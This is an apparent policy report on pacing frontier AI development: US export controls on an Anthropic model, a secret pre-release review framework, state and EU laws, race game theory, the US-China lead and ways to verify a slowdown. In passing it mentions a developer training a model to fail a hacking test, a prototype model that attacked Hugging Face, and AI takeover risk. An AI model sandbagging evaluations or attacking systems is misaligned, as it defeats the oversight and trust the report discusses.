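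Outsiders could not check either account because the letter gave no details. Anthropic's bad relations with the administration added to the doubt. The Pentagon had been trying to label the company a supply chain risk since early in the year, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking ability. S&P Global (2026) reported that the head of the export control bureau later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to.

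Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, 19 days after withdrawing it. According to DW, the department lifted the controls in return for Anthropic's promises to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department can reimpose the controls if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

The letter named Anthropic's foreign employees, so it also restricted use of the models inside the company, which none of the year's other federal actions did. This restriction was more a consequence of export law than an attempt to slow AI research. Rozenshtein notes that it could have locked out some of the people needed to fix the safeguards.

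### A request to OpenAI and a secret framework

While Anthropic's models were still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI began a limited preview on 26 June and released the model broadly on 9 July, after officials approved it. The request therefore delayed general access by about 13 days.

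No law obliged OpenAI to agree, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. For this reason, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework as voluntary in name only. OpenAI may also have agreed because a two-week delay would do it little harm. It did object to the procedure, writing that the procedure should not "become the long-term default".

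Officials finished the framework at the end of July but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, published in October by the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) listed what the public still did not know, including which models the framework covers, who has been allowed to read it, and whether a participating company may still share its models with foreign governments. The last point matters to bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, which cannot test a model before release without access to it.

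The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found (60 pages), including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The government has good reason to keep a test of hacking ability secret, since a developer could train a model to fail it. But that doesn't explain why companies' rights or the rules for choosing trusted partners should be secret too.

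Conner, who also wrote the Center for American Progress article, warns that a president could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute raised a similar worry about "politically unfavored actors", so the complaint does not come only from the president's opponents. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

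The framework also leaves out open-weight models and depends on cooperation, so it was never likely to affect Chinese developers, as Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) notes. On OpenRouter, a service that directs customers' requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare.

### The White House Accord

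On 29 September Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and ordered federal agencies that day to say "super intelligence" instead.) Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies agreed to establish:

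1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

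The Accord covers more of the development process than the June order because its first layer applies to training as well as release. But it has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. It mentions no penalties, and companies appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private, as TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) observed.

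A company could keep all these promises without delaying a model at all. An auditor might find a serious weakness, and the company could decide to fix it after the release. Amodei signed the Accord but told reporters it was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text allows the commitments to be made law later, which would make them much more useful.

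### What binding laws can stop

Several governments have passed binding laws on frontier models. Most of these laws require companies to disclose information but give officials no direct power to block a model's release.

| Law | When it applies | Main duties | Direct power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for new models since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission can require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
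| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois's SB 315 | From January 2027 | Similar to California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | None |

Developers can release a model in the EU without prior approval, but the Commission can ask for information, test the model itself and then demand changes or a withdrawal. It has had these enforcement powers for only four months, so it is not yet clear how willing it is to use them against a large American company. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the EU's rules. Even if the Commission keeps a model out of the European market, it can't stop the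 developer from training the next one in the United States.

The EU's fines are also much larger than New York's. They can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined $1.5 billion. A frontier company could treat the maximum fine for a first violation of New York's RAISE Act as an ordinary business expense. The act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but that fine is capped at $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

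The state laws might still delay a model indirectly, because California requires large developers to follow the safeguards in their own frameworks until they publicly change those frameworks. Illinois goes further and is the first state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An audit could embarrass a company into delaying a release, but the auditor can't order a delay.

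In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, a weaker law he signed the following year, kept the reporting duties but dropped the prohibition.

### Three proposals in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals on frontier AI. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), all three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, and none would override stronger state laws.

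The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the mildest. It contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could block a model but would have little in law to judge it against. As events in June showed, this puts the company in an uncomfortable position and invites accusations of favouritism.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get a regulator's approval before releasing an advanced model. Every covered release would have to wait for that approval, so an understaffed regulator could unintentionally slow the whole industry. The requirement, like any check at release, would not by itself restrict internal research.

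The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and give them legal authority that METR's staff at Anthropic lack. It would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others. It is the only one of the three that would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, as well as stop individual models.

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law. If that happened in January 2027, they would begin in the middle of 2028, by which time some forecasters expect AI to have automated most AI research. Even that date is optimistic, because unpassed bills expire when the present Congress ends on 3 January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The draft also has only one Republican backer, and the president, who wants companies to police themselves, could veto it.

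### Public opinion and political pressure

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept slower AI development in exchange for safety. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed 3,128 adults. Given a choice, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly, while 9% wanted the capabilities to develop as quickly as possible.

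That question is fairly good evidence because respondents had to choose between rules and speed. But its wording included data security as well as safety, so someone who mainly wanted to keep their medical records private would have given the same answer as someone afraid of losing control of AI.

The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn. 64% thought superhuman AI should never be developed, or not until it is proven safe and controllable, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The institute was campaigning for a prohibition at the time, and the wording favored this result, because "until it is proven safe" is an easy condition to agree to. Both surveys also predate the Hugging Face attack and the other events of 2026.

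Neither poll shows that people would base their vote on the issue. Politicians can safely ignore an opinion that 80% of voters hold if those voters care more about prices. Data centres may be different, since people can see them from their homes. The Center for American Progress reports that distrust of AI is increasingly turning into anger at data centres. Trump has said that communities should oppose them only if they want to end up "backwards and poor".

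The organised opposition to regulation is well funded. Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigns against strict AI rules, started in 2025 with more than $100 million, partly from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the Accord for the company a year later. But AI companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic has asked for compulsory testing, and more than a thousand employees of the leading companies signed the July statement. Companies can also plan for a strict rule more easily than for a surprise letter on a Friday evening. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that after the events of June, even some people in the industry who had welcomed Trump's hands-off policy began to miss Biden-style regulation.

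It has proved hard to stop American states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Since then New York and Illinois have joined California in regulating frontier developers, so there is clearly political will to require disclosure. But neither Congress nor any state has yet passed a law that lets officials hold back a profitable model.

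### Could governments lose the option?

A government that isn't ready to restrain AI now might want to later. *The Closing Window*, a June 2026 paper by Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines what could make restraint impossible by then. MIRI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence. But the analysis is also relevant to people who want only a mild slowdown, since countries would still need a way to check who was training what.

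Barnett wants to preserve the option of banning training runs above a compute threshold, supervising large clusters of AI chips and restricting research that would make small training runs more powerful. Under this plan, people could keep using existing models. Barnett identifies 15 developments that might ruin the plan and judges how hard each would be to undo.

| Type of development | Examples | Can governments undo it? |
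|---|---|---|
| Loss of control over chips | Smuggling; more countries making advanced chips | With difficulty |
| Training that needs less compute or smaller clusters | Better algorithms; training spread across many small clusters | Almost impossible for algorithms, difficult for spread-out training |
| Dangerous models | A company builds one, or someone publishes its weights | Almost impossible |
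| Political obstacles | Company lobbying; public dependence on AI; refusal of inspections | Lobbying and refusals can be reversed, dependence only with difficulty |

Better algorithms are the strongest example, because nobody can make researchers forget a discovery. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Suppose training a certain model now takes 10,000 chips and 52 days. Ten chips could do it in the same time after about 6.3 years at the slow rate or 1.7 years at the fast rate, and inspectors could not find every group of ten chips in the world.

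That range is too wide for a government to work out how long it has. The calculation also assumes that progress continues at the same speed, although a serious restriction on chips would slow it.

Smuggled chips become more useful as training becomes more efficient. A thousand hidden chips would need 520 days to train the same model today, which is probably too slow to be worth the trouble. If efficiency triples each year, they would need 58 days two years from now. Governments therefore have a reason to track chips before the missing ones matter. They are in a good position to do so because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, and a small number of large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power.

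Barnett also argues that a country cannot prove to its rivals that it has deleted a dangerous model. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and companies make many copies during training. For example, other countries have to take OpenAI's word that it locked away the prototype that attacked Hugging Face. This is a serious problem for a treaty between rivals, but Barnett accepts that it matters less to a government that supervises its own companies, can question their staff and does not need certainty.

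Publishing a dangerous model's weights would be worse still. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control once the weights are public but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible chokepoint because someone with a few could run one copy of a model but would need a data centre to run a million at once. Limits on chips could therefore contain some dangers, such as huge numbers of hacking agents, but do almost nothing about others, such as one patient person who wants help making a virus.

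The evidence is more mixed on whether society will come to depend on AI so heavily that governments no longer dare to restrict it. The Commerce Department forced Fable 5 offline even though, according to Anthropic, it was available to hundreds of millions of people. But Rozenshtein expected the government to want a quick settlement because a long ban could have shaken confidence in the whole US AI industry. Other models also remained available, and withdrawing one model for 19 days is much easier than restricting all of them for years.

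Barnett admits there are no clear points of no return, and concludes that governments should act early. The same argument applies to almost any technology in any year, so it can't justify every precaution. It works well for measures that impose little burden, such as counting chips and making companies report their models' capabilities and serious incidents. It is less convincing for the proposal to limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips, because universities and small companies would then have to rent from a handful of cloud providers.

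The US government has started on one of the easier measures. The June order directs the National Security Agency to test how well new models can hack, which gives officials some warning. But developers can decline to submit their models, and the tests do not measure how much a model speeds up AI research, which Barnett thinks governments should watch most closely.

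## Would slowing down alone hand the lead to a rival?

The most common objection to pacing is that a strict American law would leave Chinese developers free to continue at full speed. Whoever slows down alone loses customers or military power, while everyone shares any gain in safety. Even that gain may be small, because a developer that kept going would take the lead, and it may be the least careful one. AI companies have used this argument themselves. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes OpenAI's 2025 warning to the US government of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

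The same objection applies to competing companies within one country. Its strength depends on what rivals would do if the leader slowed down, and on how far ahead the leader is.

### Two kinds of race

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pace or race without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below show how much a developer values each outcome. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does best by being the only one racing.

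| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 3 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 4 | 2 |

If the rival paces, a developer gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing, and if the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race and get 2, when they could each have had 3 by pacing. A promise to pace doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking it.

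The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, while each is tempted to chase a hare. The only difference from the first game is that the 3 and the 4 are swapped.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer paces** | 4 | 0 |
| **Developer races** | 3 | 2 |

Now a developer wants to pace if the rival does. Let *p* be the probability that the rival paces. Pacing is worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Pacing is at least as good as racing when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, so *p* must be at least two thirds. Two developers who would both prefer to slow down may still race because neither is confident enough that the other will pace.

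Trust is harder with more rivals. Suppose a company has four rivals who decide independently, and the result is spoiled if even one of them races. Each rival must then be about 90% likely to slow down.

Which game the companies are playing depends on how dangerous they think AI is. If a company sees AI as an ordinary product, it wants its rivals to slow down while it takes their customers, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But a company that thinks a race could kill everyone, including its own staff, would rather slow down if its rivals do too, as in a stag hunt. Anthropic said in June that it expected to slow down if the other leading developers verifiably did the same, which fits a stag hunt. So does the July statement from the companies' employees. But such preferences are easy to claim while nobody else is slowing down, and investors may not share them.

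A government can change companies' payoffs by penalizing those that race. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a penalty of more than 1 turns the game into a stag hunt, and a penalty of more than 2 makes pacing the best choice whatever the rival does.

Nobody can impose such a penalty on the United States or China. Chatham House, a British think tank, says the two are competing for superintelligence that would give the winner a strategic advantage no rival could match. Leaders who believe this, and who expect to control whatever they build, are in a prisoner's dilemma. Leaders who think a superintelligence built in a hurry would escape its makers' control have much less to gain from racing while the other side holds back. Evidence about the danger could therefore change whether leaders think they are in a prisoner's dilemma, but each side would still need some way to check on the other.

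Real developers also choose more than once. The AI Futures Project compares their choices to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which rivals can slow down a little at a time and respond to one another, though any one of them can restart the race. A leader can start pacing, then speed up if others don't follow. Suppose this option raises the value of pacing alone from 0 to 1.5 in the stag hunt. Pacing is then the better choice when *p* is at least one third, so the leader needs half as much trust as before.

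### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known mathematical model of an AI race. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

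A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, a team that lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *s* × *e*. But among *n* equally careful teams, it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = μ/(*en*). With μ and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and five teams each choose 0.2.

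The table gives the chance of disaster according to the model's formulas, with μ set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's capability known | Each knows its own | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Having more teams or more enmity makes the race more dangerous here. So does knowing how capable the teams are, because a team that knows it is weak, or knows that a rival is close behind, has more reason to cut corners.

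When everyone's capabilities are known, the leader's safety depends only on its lead over the second team, Δ. The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. Below that maximum, a leader with twice the lead can be twice as safe and still win.

These percentages are not forecasts. In the model, there is a single winner, nothing happens after the win, precautions never make a product better, and teams cannot reach agreements or face regulation. Leaving out agreements and regulation matters for the result about information. When OpenAI and Anthropic published their models' pretraining losses in late 2026, they may have shown rivals how close the race was, but regulators need the same kind of data to enforce a limit. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

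### How long is the lead?

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones by taking an open-weight model's score on a general index and finding when a public closed model first reached it. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched the score of Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

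When Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, the gap was only 64 days. It had grown by 29 days without either model changing, and it will keep growing until a follower releases something better. Such figures depend heavily on the date. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that in October, when Moonshot first offered the model to customers, it scored higher on another index than every closed model except Claude Opus 5.5.

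The gap is wider in cybersecurity. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry compared models for Epoch AI using an index of hacking tests. The best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had estimated that the previous version was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models.

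The measured gap depends as much on the choice of test as on the subject tested. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on public ones but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model for questions they have seen, intentionally or not, so public tests probably make followers look closer to the lead than they are.

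Estimates of China's position also include Chinese models whose weights are not public. In *America and China*, an essay for the Hoover Institution magazine Freedom Frequency, the writer Dan Wang estimates that the American lead is fairly long. Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek estimated a shorter lead in internal discussions in October, according to Parekh, who relays a report in The Information.

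| Who is behind | Basis of the estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model, 3 December | General index (Raschka) | About 3 months |
| Open-weight models, average since January | Epoch Capabilities Index, in May | 4 months |
| Best open-weight model, October | Hacking tests (Barry) | 6 to 7 months |
| China | DeepSeek researchers' judgement | 3 to 6 months |
| China | AI Futures Project's judgement | 4 to 8 months |
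| China | Wang's judgement | 6 to 9 months |
| China, if the United States halted | AI Futures Project's estimate of the time to catch up | About 1 year |

Benchmarks leave out the stronger models that Anthropic and OpenAI have not released, so the American lead is probably longer than the public scores suggest. Chinese companies may have unreleased models too, and an American president deciding whether to slow down would not know exactly how good they were.

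The AI Futures Project expects that if American companies halted, China would need more time to catch up than the present gap suggests, because Chinese companies copy some of their progress from American ones. If China is six months behind and would need a year to catch up without new American work to copy, it would be moving at half its present speed. In that case, the gap would not close if American companies slowed to half speed instead of halting. But the estimate comes from a group that favours pacing, and it is untested because no leader has ever stopped.

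A one-year lead would be enough for some of the measures proposed. By Lifland's estimates, a 60- to 90-day waiting period would use up two to five months of it. A 15% cap on research compute could use up the whole lead if Chinese developers kept going at full speed, but would use up much less if slowing American developers also slowed Chinese ones.

### How a leader pulls its rivals along

Distillation is the most direct way that a follower's progress depends on the leader's. If the leader's public models stop improving, a follower has nothing better to copy. Copying also helps a follower approach the frontier much more than push beyond it.

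Leaders can weaken this link without slowing down. Anthropic and OpenAI began policing distillation much more aggressively in September. According to Chinese researchers cited by Parekh, the two companies' newest models leave a statistical fingerprint in their text and give weaker answers to suspicious accounts. DeepSeek's researchers thought the American lead could grow to nine months if the companies blocked distillation completely. They have no obvious reason to favour an American slowdown, so their estimate is useful independent support for the idea that followers depend on the leader.

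Rivals also learn from the leader's methods. A published paper or a researcher who changes jobs can save them months of failed experiments. If the leader slows down, it discovers fewer methods for them to use. Secrecy would also limit what rivals learn, but it would make the leader's safety work harder for outsiders to check.

A rival could steal the model itself. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from secure against a determined foreign government, so if they race to superhuman AI, China might steal the model almost immediately. It suggests that slowing down while rushing to improve security could give the United States a larger lead when a lead matters most. Amodei gave security as one reason for delaying Anthropic's next pretraining run. The argument holds only if companies use the time to secure their models.

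These links become less important as followers do more of their own research. Kimi's October scores are hard to explain by copying alone, since Kimi beat several of the models it might have copied. A slowdown in the United States would therefore slow Chinese companies somewhat, though probably less than American ones.

### The advantage in computing power

The American lead in chips is much larger than the lead in models. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest for AI, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated this for Epoch AI in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*. They used satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to estimate how much electricity the computers could draw, and Huawei's sales to estimate which chips were inside.

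The Chinese site at Horinger has an estimated capacity equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. It could have 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, and two other Chinese sites may be slightly larger. The gap between the United States and China as a whole is smaller. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, a ratio of about seven to one.

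This advantage supports a more optimistic answer to the race objection. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the ratio at nine to one and argues that it matters more than a few months' lead in research. As AI models do more of the research, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers as well as more experiments. The United States could therefore slow down now and still move faster than China later.

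A cap on research compute would remove much of this advantage. Suppose all American companies cut capabilities research from 64% of their compute to 15% while Chinese companies stayed at 64%. A nine-to-one advantage in research compute would fall to about two to one. If three American companies each had a third of the American total and China pooled its chips in a single project, that project would have more research compute than any one of them. Parrack discusses such pooling as one of the main objections to the argument.

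### Can export controls widen the lead?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. If the restrictions work, they give American companies more time to spend on safety. Chinese developers have got around them by buying smuggled chips and legally renting chips in data centres abroad.

Renting became the more popular method after a crackdown on smuggling about a year ago. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post estimate that Chinese companies would rent the equivalent of a million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the capacity of Horinger, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Parekh reports that Moonshot got most of its access to Nvidia chips by renting, and that those chips were vital to training Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro.

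In November the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips. A data centre needs a licence to use the chips if it supplies significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Shipments of the chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The rule took effect on 19 November and existing data centres have 90 days to comply, so it is too early to say how well it works. Moonshot has already dropped a $150 million deal in Indonesia, but a Chinese company could still try to rent through a front company.

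China can't yet replace these chips with its own. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy, limits how many chips Huawei can make. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte, for about 100 times as much computing power in total. If Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

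Software for Chinese chips is also less mature, and Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training when they can get them. But Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. The Chinese delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that claim.

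The United States could also give away its lead by selling advanced chips to China. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Nvidia stopped all sales to China in November, and the Chinese government had already been blocking imports of Nvidia chips to make companies buy Chinese ones. Export controls may therefore lengthen the US lead for a few years and then shorten it, if they help Chinese chipmakers grow.

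So far, an advantage of seven or nine to one in computing power has produced a lead of only a few months in public models, partly because Chinese companies could rent chips and copy answers. Another reason is that a frontier training run needs perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and Horinger alone has about that many. Chip controls limit how many experiments a country can run and how many customers it can serve, but they are much less likely to keep it from training any frontier model.

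### The case for not slowing down at all

Wang thinks the United States should try to extend its lead, and that Americans need to settle their fears about AI to do so. The strongest argument against a unilateral delay is that the size of the lead is so uncertain. Estimates run from three to nine months, and a government that overestimated the lead might find out only when a Chinese company released a better model.

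A country that slows down and loses its lead could find it too late to recover. If automated research goes five times as fast as human research, a country that automates it three months early makes 15 months of ordinary progress before its rival begins. A lead of a few months, which hardly matters today, could then decide who controls the most powerful technology in the world. Supporters of pacing answer that the United States can speed up again if China gets close, but governments are slow to notice things and slower to repeal laws. If the lead is four months and a reversal takes five, China could catch up before the United States speeds up again.

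The risk of losing the lead to a rival is a good reason to start with a slowdown that uses only a small part of the lead, and to end it automatically if the rival catches up. It is a weaker reason to do nothing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months while American companies were moving as fast as they could. Speed did not give them a lasting lead, and it will not give them one if China can steal what they build. The shrinking gap is also a problem for supporters of a slowdown, though, because a lead that disappears so quickly leaves little time for one.

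The disagreement is as much about AI as about China. Suppose, with invented numbers, that racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and a 10% chance that China gets superintelligence first if there is no catastrophe. Slowing down would raise that chance to 30%. If a Chinese success would be half as bad as a catastrophe, slowing down is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe to about 11% or less. If a Chinese success would be just as bad as a catastrophe, slowing down isn't worthwhile even if it eliminates the risk of catastrophe.

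In the AI Futures Project's illustration, pacing lowers the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to 40%, and anyone who accepts those numbers should slow down even in that last case. But someone who puts the risk at only 5% should keep racing, even if a slowdown would remove the risk entirely, unless they think a Chinese success would be much less than half as bad as a catastrophe.

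## Could a slowdown be agreed between countries and checked?

The United States and China could both slow down without either falling behind the other, but neither would trust the other's promise to do so. Agreement on limits between countries may depend on whether each can check that the others are complying, according to the Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). Each government would need to know where the other's large stocks of AI chips are, what they are being used for, and whether any are hidden.

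### Finding the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising things to verify. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. With so few suppliers, inspectors could use sales records to trace the chips to their buyers.

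The most detailed plan for an internationally agreed and verified slowdown is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from MIRI. Each country would have 120 days to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. It would also have to update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips.

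A register misses chips that their owners don't declare, and sales records don't show where a chip goes once a smuggler has it. MIRI estimated in 2025 that smugglers had already brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China.

Large data centres are hard to hide. An H100 chip draws 700 watts, roughly as much as an average American home, so a data centre with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much electricity as a small city. Satellites can detect its power lines and waste heat. Someone could disguise a data centre as an aluminium smelter, which needs similar amounts of power, so MIRI suggests inspecting smelters too.

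Smaller sites do not stand out like this. The table uses MIRI's figures for how quickly a hidden cluster could perform 10²⁴ operations, the most its draft would allow for one training run.

| Hidden cluster, in H100 equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Best ways for another country to find it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Satellites, electricity use, sales records, inspections, whistleblowers |
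| 10,000 | 1.2 days | The same, and watching the black market |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Sales records, black market, inspections, whistleblowers; satellites are unreliable |
| 100 | 117 days | Sales records, black market, inspections, whistleblowers |
| 16 | 2 years | Sales records, black market, whistleblowers; inspections are unreliable |

A cluster of about 1,000 chips could break the limit of 10²⁴ operations in 12 days, and MIRI is not sure anyone would find it. But that limit is well below the frontier. The same chips would need about seven months to train the 200-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, which was just above the EU threshold.

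### Telling inference from training

Countries would want to keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to check that a data centre was running models and not training new ones. They could monitor its electricity use and network traffic, or change the hardware so that it was suitable only for running models.

Slower network cables are one way to hinder training while still letting chips serve customers. When thousands of chips train a model together, they constantly exchange large updates to its parameters, whereas a chip that answers customers sends mostly text. If inspectors limited each rack of chips to 10 megabytes a second, which is plenty for text, an update to a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would take about 28 hours to send. In ordinary training, chips exchange such updates many times an hour.

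Researchers are working on training methods that exchange updates much less often, and these would weaken the restriction. A country could also use a legal, inference-only data centre to generate practice attempts for reinforcement learning, and a small hidden cluster of illegal chips to update the model with them.

Inspectors could catch some of this by rerunning a random sample of jobs to see whether they get the same output. If they rerun one job in 1,000, a company that passes off 5,000 training jobs as inference has less than a 1% chance of going undetected. But the two sides would have to agree on whose computer reruns the jobs, because the inspectors' machine might leak the company's secrets and the company's machine might be rigged.

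Chips that reliably reported their own activity would reduce the need for inspectors on site. MIRI cites an estimate that developing versions secure against covert tampering by a government would take two to five years. Until then, its draft agreement would place inspectors in data centres and keep any chips they could not monitor switched off.

Proving that nobody was training a model would no longer be enough to verify a slowdown. In 2025 MIRI wrote that it wasn't obvious that existing models could bring superintelligence much closer just by running. But by mid-2026 Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code and carrying out experiments. A data centre that only ran existing models could therefore do a lot of AI research, so inspectors would have to know what the models were working on. MIRI warned that this kind of monitoring might become impossible if AI capabilities advanced too far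 before an agreement.

### Watching researchers

Some improvements in algorithms need few chips, so MIRI would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or much cheaper to train. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. The small number of researchers makes this more feasible. MIRI puts the research staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and the group critical to frontier development probably numbers in the hundreds.

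Defining what researchers may not work on is harder. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) builds on MIRI's draft but deliberately leaves that question open. Interviewers can't check much without a more specific rule. Even with one, a few people trying out a new approach on ordinary computers would be nearly impossible to detect.

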